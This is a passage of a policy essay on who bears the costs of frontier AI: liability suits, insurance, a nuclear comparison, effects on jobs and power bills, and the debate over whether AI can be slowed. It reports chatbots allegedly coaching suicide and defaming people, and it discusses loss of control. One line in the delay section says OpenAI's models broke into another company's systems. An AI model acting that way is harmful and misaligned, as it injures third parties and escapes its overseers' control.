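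The states have an easier task than the families, because an attorney general who sues over a deceptive claim generally does not have to prove that it led to a particular death. But a company can avoid this kind of liability by promising less, without making anything safer. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and that possibility gives it a reason to say less about those risks.

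Most of the people harmed in these cases were using the product, so none of the plaintiffs is quite the bystander of economic theory. The plaintiffs suing over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University come closer. They are victims and relatives who allege that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The company also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. If courts accept these arguments, developers will have little financial reason to prevent their customers from hurting strangers. If courts reject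 them entirely, a developer could have to pay for a crime even when a library book would have helped the criminal just as much.

Defamation by AI can also harm people who have never used the product, and results in court are mixed. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit against Google, whose Bard chatbot allegedly accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes the judge calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", though she relied on ordinary precedents in this early ruling.

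The largest payment so far is for copyright infringement. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books. That is about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, but it was a much heavier burden a year earlier, when the company agreed to pay it. Copyright owners had two advantages over most victims of AI. They could list the books involved, and American law sets damages for each work, so they didn't have to prove how much each download had cost the author.

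European law is about to make it easier for victims to get compensation. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but a revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. Victims will be able to claim for death, injury and property damage without proving negligence. In the United States, senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

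### When the harm is larger than the company

A court cannot collect more than a company has. Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000, because they would lose everything either way. For the same reason, a utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

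The same reasoning applies to a company as valuable as Anthropic, which was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that its AI does $10 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $40 billion would halve that chance. (These figures are invented.)

1. **Society's saving.** The chance of harm falls by half a percentage point. Half a percent of $10 trillion is $50 billion, so the precaution is worth $10 billion more than it costs.
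2. **The company's saving.** The company can lose only what it is worth. Half a percent of $1.75 trillion is $8.75 billion.
3. **The decision.** The company would be spending $40 billion to save $8.75 billion, so it declines.

The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $8 trillion.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose that, in the example, a court would excuse the company if it took the precaution and hold it liable for everything if it did not. Taking the precaution would then save the company its whole expected loss of $17.5 billion (1 percent of $1.75 trillion), instead of half of it. The company would still decline, but it would accept once it was worth $4 trillion. However, this works only if the court knows which precautions a careful AI company should take. Anyone harmed despite those precautions also gets no compensation.

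Victims could also collect less than the $1.75 trillion. That figure is the market value of Anthropic's shares, which would collapse after a catastrophe. The company had $131 billion on hand before it went public, or about 1.3 percent of the harm in the example. And if the catastrophe alone would ruin the company, the threat of lawsuits gives it no additional reason to be careful, because its shareholders would lose their money anyway.

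The example leaves out several reasons why a real company might take the precaution. A disaster of that size could kill the managers or their families, and it would disgrace any managers who survived and might send some to prison. Fear of these outcomes gives managers a reason for caution that does not depend on the share price, and the law gives directors of a public benefit corporation room to act on it. Large investment funds also own shares in thousands of other companies, so they would lose far more than their stake in Anthropic and might want Anthropic to spend the $40 billion.

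The example also omits things that make the problem worse. Courts may not find the company liable. Its managers may put the risk at only a tenth of a percent, perhaps because optimistic people start AI companies. A precaution that takes time also reduces the company's chance of winning the prize in the race models. On balance, the example probably understates the problem for a company level with its rivals and overstates it for one whose founders are frightened and firmly in control.

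Ability to pay matters less for smaller disasters. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Trout expected the bill to bankrupt most of the startups and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but those judgements were based on finances in mid-2025. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion then, and could now pay $20 billion out of cash.

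### Insurers as private regulators

Car insurers charge reckless drivers more, and insurers could in principle do the same to reckless AI companies. They can inspect a company, make it follow safety standards, refuse to cover it, or refuse to pay if it was grossly negligent. But insurance also makes people less careful, because somebody else will pay. Trout asks when the first effect outweighs the second. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research.)

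Trout argues that insurers can help most with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. Buyers already punish companies for faulty products but not for endangering strangers, and people tend to ignore disasters they have never seen. Trout also points to safety research, which is expensive upfront and helps rivals who copy it. A single insurer covering all the big developers would gain from research that made any of them safer, so it would have a reason to pay for it.

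AI companies are unlikely to buy enough of this insurance voluntarily, for the reason Shavell gave in 1986. If the person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, seven tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims, and in the example above the share is more than four fifths. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warned that this tends to make companies more careful only when the insurer can observe how careful they are, and can otherwise make them less careful. It can also shut out small companies that cannot afford the cover.

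An insurer can check whether an AI company has locked its server rooms, but would find it much harder to check whether a model will behave well once it is running thousands of copies of itself, or even whether the staff who tested it were in a hurry. METR had privileged access to Anthropic and still could not find an upper limit to what one model could do. An insurer would struggle to price that risk, and if it charged careful and careless companies the same premium, they would have no financial incentive from the insurance to be careful.

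The insurance market is also too small for the worst cases. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover in total, one five-hundredth of the harm in the example. Property and casualty insurers in the United States have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Trout therefore wants a few large developers to join a compulsory scheme that covers catastrophes but not routine accidents, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

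Existing policies do nearly the reverse. In late 2025 Trout judged that they probably covered most small AI accidents, such as false statements by a chatbot, because insurers had written them without thinking about AI. Catastrophes were largely uninsured. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any single mistake. Insurers have since been moving to exclude small AI accidents too. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI, and by July 2026 Claims Journal was reporting growing interest in them. An exclusion may encourage care because it leaves the policyholder with the loss, but it also removes the insurer's financial reason to inspect, which no other outsider has.

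### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear accidents are rare but can be enormous, and since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has set out who pays for them in the United States. The operator of a large nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what happens to any remaining claims. The same cover pays whether the operator or one of its suppliers was at fault, so victims do not have to work out which company to sue.

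Because nuclear operators share the bill in the second layer, each has a reason to worry about careless plants elsewhere. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which cost the insurers about $71 million, the operators founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. A shared scheme would give AI companies a similar reason to care about each other's safety and to tell each other about dangerous failures. But each company would also pay less for its own accidents, which weakens its incentive to prevent them, so the scheme would need inspectors with enforcement power.

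Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy, because the industry does not pay for the worst accidents. An AI scheme of the same size would cover 0.16 percent of a $10 trillion harm. The insurance has also always operated alongside a federal regulator that licenses every reactor and can shut it down. The nuclear record is therefore evidence that insurance can support a regulator, but it offers little evidence about whether insurance could replace one.

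### Jobs and electricity bills

Liability applies to legal wrongs, and much of the harm AI causes is not a legal wrong. A translator who loses work to a chatbot cannot sue its maker for this, just as a candle maker could not sue an electricity company. Customers also gain part of what the translator loses, because they now pay less. Economists do not usually count such a loss as a market failure, so it is a better argument for helping or compensating the translator than for limiting AI development.

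Economists disagree about the size of the loss. In 2025, Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated from American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on hours or earnings. Both findings can be true, because a company can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. Both studies used data from before the much stronger models of 2026, so neither is a good guide to what is happening now.

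Workers who keep their jobs may lose skills. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus never mentions this. One of his examples is a Polish study of doctors who had become used to AI assistance in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, compared with 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop, but if AI was responsible, the harm fell on patients.

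Data centres can raise the electricity bills of people who live nowhere near one. PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to make sure enough power plants will be available. Its independent market monitor estimated that demand from data centres, including expected growth, added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year starting in June 2025. That is about $140 a person, though businesses pay some of it.

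More demand does not always raise electricity prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that American states whose electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. The wires and poles cost much the same however much power runs through them, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share. The net effect on prices depends on whether the region has spare power plants and on who pays for new ones. State regulators can charge data centres for the equipment they require, which would prevent much of the rise in other customers' bills without slowing AI.

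### Children and people abroad

Many teenagers use the kind of product at issue in the Character.AI cases. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, which found that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly. Courts deal with the gravest cases, but families are unlikely to sue over a child who is merely lonelier, and it would be hard to show that a chatbot caused the loneliness.

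Nobody has a good estimate of how many children chatbots hurt or help, and usage figures don't measure this. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. But many people have suicidal thoughts that AI didn't cause, and some of these users may have found the conversation useful. Measures meant to protect children can also hurt them. When Character.AI announced its ban, lawyers for the families suing it worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect children who had become dependent.

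Parents do not always get to decide whether their children use AI, even though that decision is supposed to be theirs. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide.

About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and cannot vote for the legislators who could constrain its frontier AI companies. Their governments can restrict AI products at home, but they cannot stop a laboratory in California from training a model, and if the laboratory lost control of it, the effects would spread beyond California. With the charity Oxfam, Chakravorti has compiled a register of AI risks, currently 103 entries, which is meant to record who bore each harm. He argues that most of these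 people neither consented nor got anything in return.

One of his examples is the Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could train its models to avoid it. Time magazine reported in 2023 that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama said that workers could earn more than Time reported and that its fee also covered other costs. The workers agreed to the job, though some said it left them traumatised. Another example, a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, is weaker evidence about frontier companies, because the Dutch authorities ran that system and it had nothing to do with chatbots.

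### Savers

People can also lose money on AI without choosing to invest in it. Pension funds and index funds buy the shares and bonds of large companies more or less automatically, and those companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its sales to that customer.

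Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's main figures. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank also thinks this borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If so, families with mortgages are paying for data centres even if they own no shares.

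The Bank found that the UK financial system had been resilient and credited AI investment with supporting global growth. It did not predict a crash. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, then recovered part of it, with little effect on other markets. Investors who bought those shares hoping to profit have no complaint against the AI companies if the price falls. The loss becomes an externality if it spreads, for instance if funds that lost money on AI have to sell government bonds or banks stop lending to unrelated businesses.

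Constraining AI development could cause the same losses. The Bank warned that the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, and a binding limit on new models might lead them to do so. The more AI debt pension funds hold, the more a slowdown will cost people who had no part in the AI race.

### Who gets the gains

Users have received a great deal in return. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans in an online experiment how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which came to $97 billion for 2024 across about 82 million users. The leading companies' revenue from generative AI was roughly $7 billion. People's answers to such questions are unreliable, and many would switch to something else if they gave up AI. But even if the estimate is five times too high, the benefit to users still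 exceeded the companies' revenue.

So companies fail to collect most of the benefits of AI and also fail to pay for some of the harm. These two errors do not cancel out, even roughly, because they affect different decisions. A company that captures too little of the benefit may build too few useful services, which is a reason to subsidise those services. But the uncaptured benefit does not lead the company to spend $40 billion on a precaution that mostly protects strangers.

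The gains and losses also go to different people. Shareholders and early employees of AI companies have gained the most. A student who gets free tutoring may well be better off even after paying a higher electricity bill. An illustrator who has lost half her clients probably is not, and the student's gain does not help her unless a government taxes somebody and passes the money on to her.

### Whether anyone agreed to the risk

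Anthropic's investors agreed to the risk in the ordinary sense, since they could read the warnings in its prospectus before buying shares. Adult users accept the terms of service, but few read them, and the terms cover the service rather than the chance that a later model escapes control. Bystanders have agreed to nothing. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" for them alongside its prospectus. This would tell bystanders what risks they face, but they could not decline those risks the way an investor can by not buying shares.

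In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed that people who impose a much larger risk on others than they face in return should compensate those who get hurt. The pilot of a small plane, for example, imposes such a risk on people on the ground. Drivers endanger each other about equally, so nobody has much of a grievance about the ordinary risks of traffic. Fletcher's test is more workable than a rule that nobody may endanger others without their consent, which would be far too strict. That rule would ban driving, since no driver has permission from every pedestrian, and it would give each person on Earth a veto over every new technology.

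By this test, frontier companies owe a lot. A loss of control over AI would endanger a Kenyan farmer far more than anything the farmer does could endanger Anthropic. Companies can compensate people for lost jobs, false accusations and even many deaths, even if courts award that compensation badly. Compensation fails for the largest risks, because a company cannot pay people after a catastrophe that has killed them or bankrupted the company. The only alternatives are to pay people for the risk in advance, which nobody has proposed on a global scale, or to give them some say over how large the risk may be.

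Voting gives people a say without giving each of them a veto. Citizens accept the risks of nuclear power, even if they voted against it, partly because a legislature they helped elect set the safety rules. A binding limit on AI would be legitimate for the same reason, at least in the countries that adopted it. A legislature could also choose no limit after reviewing the evidence, and that would be a form of consent too. The need for consent is therefore a clearer argument for public control of the decision than for a particular speed of development. People waiting for a cure that AI might find have not agreed to a delay either, and they have as much right to be heard as anyone else.

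## The argument that AI development cannot be stopped

Some people in the industry think a public vote on how much AI risk to accept would change very little. In their view, advanced AI is worth so much that somebody will build it, and a company or country that holds back merely lets somebody else go first.

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all jobs, has published a strong version of this argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley and reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

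Amodei (2026) has a similar worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* but draws a different conclusion. He expects AI to be worth trillions of dollars a year, and in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls it a "glittering prize" and says people will find it "very difficult" to restrain in any way. Quartz took this as a warning not to trust anybody inside the race to slow it down. But "very difficult" is weaker than "impossible", and in the same essay Amodei calls for export controls on hardware and legal limits on AI surveillance.

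At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever builds advanced AI will gain an enormous economic or military advantage.
2. Several companies and countries can build it, or soon will be able to.
3. If one of them holds back, another will take the advantage.
4. So restraint can change who builds advanced AI, and perhaps when, but not whether anybody does.

Some people defend the third step by arguing that technology follows a fixed path whatever anyone decides. Others argue that nobody can hold back competing companies, or that nobody can hold back competing countries.

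### Whether technology follows a fixed path

Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover technologies rather than choose them. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon takes the next step. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and street grids after more than 10,000 years apart.

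These examples show that an invention rarely depends on one person. They are weaker evidence about restraint, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell. A list of things people invented also leaves out everything they could have invented and didn't. Local conditions mattered even in the Aztecs' region, where people put wheels on small figurines but never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

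Valuable inventions can also go undeveloped for years. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives the example of penicillin in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

Barnett and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They firmly predict only that people will develop technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages and have no good substitute. They point out that nuclear power had substitutes and that human cloning would take decades to make a country more competitive. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test, and many countries built those despite efforts to prevent it.

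The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports the claim that a powerful technology cannot be stopped. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Most countries that could have afforded nuclear weapons did not build them. This is not very reassuring about AI, because if a system that nobody can control is dangerous to everyone, one careless developer may be enough to cause the harm.

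The essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If a start-up's engineers can bring full automation forward, laws can presumably delay it, even if they cannot prevent it.

It would also leave open what kind of AI people build. Luke Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, replied to Mechanize that "differential tech development is achievable", meaning that people can speed up some technologies relative to others, such as safer ones relative to more dangerous ones. Barnett, one of Mechanize's own authors, once argued something similar. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022), he wrote that a world that restricts computing power will end up with different AI from a world that restricts data, and that some kinds are easier to align. The later Mechanize essay predicts that humanity will develop "roughly" the same technologies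 whatever it chooses. But an AI that people can control might be roughly the same technology as one they cannot, and most of the dispute about safety is about that difference.

### Five technologies that people held back

People have slowed or abandoned a fair number of technologies, for very different reasons and at very different prices.

| Technology | Who held it back | For how long | Commercial cost |
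|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Biologists themselves, then US research funders | About seven months for some experiments, then several years of loosening rules | Small, because there was hardly any industry yet |
| Human cloning | Dozens of governments, and most scientists | Nearly 30 years so far | Small, because few people would pay for it |
| Supersonic airliners | The US Congress and aviation regulator | More than 50 years over American land | About $1 billion of public money already spent, and most of Concorde's possible routes |
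| Nuclear power | Regulators, voters and electricity companies in some countries | Decades | Very large: American companies cancelled more than 100 reactors |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Eventually every government | Since 1987, with no end planned | Moderate: about 2 percent of sales for the largest producer |

The pause in recombinant DNA research is the nearest thing to a successful voluntary pause. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until they knew more about the danger. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions. Genentech, founded the following year, helped make human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the drug went on sale in 1982. The commercial value of the technology turned out to be huge, but in 1974 no company stood to lose its customers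 by waiting, and the scientists expected to start again soon.

Human cloning shows that restraint can last without a single worldwide law. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since, even though the United States has no federal ban. But Barnett and colleagues are right that a clone takes a generation to grow up, so a country that abstains gives up little.

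The United States stopped developing supersonic airliners while its rivals carried on. Congress cut off money for Boeing's aircraft in 1971, and two years later the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered its repeal. Britain and France built Concorde, but only 14 ever served with airlines, and the two governments never recovered its development costs. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year. The United States came out ahead by quitting, because supersonic airliners had little commercial value.

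Some countries restrained nuclear power even though it was valuable and restraint was expensive. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never sold electricity commercially. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Fear of accidents was one cause of this restraint, along with rising building costs and slower growth in electricity demand than expected. France kept building reactors, and China later did too, so restraint did not spread to every country.

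Ozone-depleting chemicals, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans, are the best example of a global limit on a profitable product. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, spent more than a decade opposing regulation. In 1986 it supported an international limit, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which all countries have since joined. The evidence of harm had grown stronger, but DuPont's interests had changed too. It expected to sell the replacements, which cost more to make and would find few buyers without a common limit on CFCs.

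Like DuPont, the frontier companies asking for common limits in 2026 could obey a limit without losing customers to a rival. But DuPont could offer its customers another chemical that did the same job, whereas a frontier company under a pause could offer only the models people already use.

None of the five technologies offered a prize comparable to the one Amodei describes. Recombinant DNA came closest in eventual value, and people accepted a short delay in developing it. Cloning and supersonic airliners offered little, while nuclear power and CFCs had substitutes. So there is good historical evidence that governments can slow a valuable technology for years, but no example of the whole world giving up one that promised a quick and decisive advantage. Few technologies have promised such an advantage, so the lack of an example is weaker evidence that AI development cannot be stopped than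 it seems.

### Whether governments can hold companies back

Governments often stop companies from selling profitable products, so the claim that nobody can restrain companies is the easiest to refute. Grace points out that from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban may have been a terrible decision, but demand for a vaccine and the potential profit did not prevent it. In 2026, the US government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks.

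Race models show that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it stops alone. This does not mean a company can ignore a law that also binds its rivals. Whether such a law can cover everyone it needs to is a harder question.

Barnett and colleagues offer three cases in which governments failed to control a technology. Catholic monarchies censored printers but failed to stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, but the software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years.

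In all three cases, people could copy the thing the government wanted to control. The same is true of a finished AI model once its developer publishes it or someone steals it. Training a new frontier model is different, since it requires data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. For now, limits on training are therefore closer to limits on nuclear plants than to limits on encryption. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) predicts that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers go beyond today's frontier without big data centres. Controlling large data centres can therefore delay development but not prevent it indefinitely.

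### Whether countries can hold back: the China objection

If the United States restrains its companies, China may not restrain its own. In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that if it pulled away "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

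Those remarks are about how bad a Chinese victory would be. The objection also depends on the claim that China would refuse to slow down if the United States did, and the remarks are not evidence for that.

China already restricts its AI companies. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The 2023 rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for closer monitoring of AI risks and more support for AI research and computing infrastructure. Much of this regulation is censorship. It shows that Beijing is willing to make AI companies wait before a release, but it does not limit how fast they may develop stronger models.

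The United States and China have also started talking. Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning. In November, Bessent announced a dialogue on superintelligence. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents and expected to share methods of testing advanced models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow down.

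The clearest public refusal that autumn came from Washington. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported that when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Star (2026) reported that soon afterwards he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. A Chinese official who wanted to avoid limits could quote him as proof that the Americans will never stop developing AI.

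Grace pointed out in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. She also observed that countries with very different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies without a treaty. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, even though China might have gained from leading in human genetic engineering.

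*Against racing to AGI* goes further, arguing that racing would be a mistake even for a purely selfish country. Supporters of racing think that the first country to control AGI could dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice with made-up payoffs, where a higher number is better for the country making the choice:

| The country's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
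|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 1 |

On the supporters' numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 2 to 1 because a race leaves both countries less time to prevent disasters. Even if researchers learned to align AI perfectly, somebody could misuse it, or a country falling behind could start a war to avoid being dominated. Racing also undermines safety research, because a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use to a country that has decided not to stop.

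They lower the 4 to 3 because a small lead might not bring domination, and rivals could shrink that lead by stealing the leader's models, copying them or sabotaging its data centres. Racing against a rival that holds back is then no better than holding back too.

If the rival races, racing still has a higher payoff than holding back, 1 to 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so they illustrate the argument but don't prove it. Anyone who thinks that even a small lead would be decisive can restore the 4.

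Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also denied that the race had begun. In 2025 governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They cited work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found neither the rhetoric nor the concentration of resources one would expect if China were racing to AGI. That evidence is now more than a year old, and China's approach may have changed since. But it suggests that American talk of a race overstated China's efforts at the time.

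Threatening to sabotage a rival's most advanced projects is one way to hold it back without its consent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow AI for a while, but if projects became too secure to hack, the threat would depend on missiles.

### Grace's case that people gave up too early

When Grace wrote her essay in December 2022, many people who feared that AI could cause human extinction hardly discussed slowing its development. She complained that they were willing to try to design a perfectly safe superintelligence but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She tentatively guessed that slowing down was right, but her main point was that people had dismissed the idea without examining it.

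She argues in part that the prize may be an illusion, because an AI that kills its makers is worth nothing to them, however much a working one would earn. She illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build, which costs 1. A player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. But if either player builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 and there is nothing left to take.

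- If neither builds, both get 0.
- If one builds, the builder can expect −1 and the other −10.
- If both build, each can expect −6.

Each player should therefore do whatever the other does. With the other numbers unchanged, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and never if it is above 90 percent. Between those figures, players who trust each other can both stop. The game treats losing to a rival as being as bad as being destroyed. A player who thinks extinction is worse would refuse to build first at a lower probability of disaster.

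The essay met several objections, some of which Grace had anticipated. One, which she attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that campaigns for restraint mostly slow down the people who listen, so the least careful developers get ahead. This is a serious objection to unilateral restraint but a much weaker one to a law that also binds careless developers.

Barnett, writing four days after Grace, sympathised with many of her arguments but worried about badly aimed rules. He argued that if a law blocks one ingredient of AI, the others keep improving, so lifting the law later could cause a sudden jump in ability. He feared that strict copyright rules might keep useful data from alignment researchers while doing little about the dangerous parts of AI development. Grace was less concerned about aim, arguing that ignorant regulation slows things down every day, usually unintentionally. She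 is probably right that a clumsy rule can cause delay, but Barnett objected that some delays do more harm than good.

According to *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, the idea of slowing AI became far more popular among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) after Grace's essay. By September 2026 the heads of the biggest companies were endorsing it too. In that sense she was right that people had written it off too soon. But she had also guessed that convincing the ten most important AI lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown. Persuading them seems to have been easier than she expected but less useful, since several now say they are convinced and the main result so far has been a few weeks of paused training at OpenAI.

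### What a delay can achieve

Like Mechanize, Grace thinks that people probably won't avoid AGI forever and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, though she suspects that regulation often delays things for longer. Delaying AGI could still be worthwhile even if it eventually arrives, just as medicine is worthwhile even though every patient eventually dies.

Most proposals to constrain AI development would delay it. A safety test or a 90-day waiting period does not require anyone to stop AI forever, so showing that the technology will arrive eventually is not an objection to such rules. Opponents have to show that the delay would do more harm than good, and Barnett and colleagues go on to argue that faster automation would be better for people.

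Grace lists several ways an extra year could help. Safety researchers and policymakers would get another year of work done. Rival governments might reach an agreement, since international politics changes often. Public opinion can also shift quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020, so people might come to support a longer delay during that year. The biologists at Asilomar needed only seven months to agree on precautions that let their work continue.

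Delay can also change who gets a technology first, which can matter a great deal even if someone is bound to build it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded American colleagues to keep some of their nuclear research secret, including a result showing that very pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists had concluded that graphite would not work and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Nazi Germany never built an atomic bomb, though historians disagree about how much the secrecy slowed its project, which had many other problems.

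The same example counts against slowing down only the more careful side, because a delay that binds one country gives its rivals time to catch up. Even a delay that binds everyone can achieve little, since chips keep improving during a pause and development may be faster when it resumes. Grace also acknowledges Amodei's point about the 2023 pause proposal, that safety researchers may learn more from advanced models. If only a limited amount of delay is possible, it may be better to save it until the models are close to dangerous. That reason for postponing a pause is much weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems.

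## The argument that faster AI progress is worth its risks

Any delay to a useful technology postpones its benefits, and with AI that could mean lives lost. Some people conclude that governments should welcome fast AI development, or even speed it up. They accept that constraint could slow AI down, but they reject the third premise of the case for constraint, that the reduction in risk would be worth the delay.

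### Techno-optimism and accelerationism

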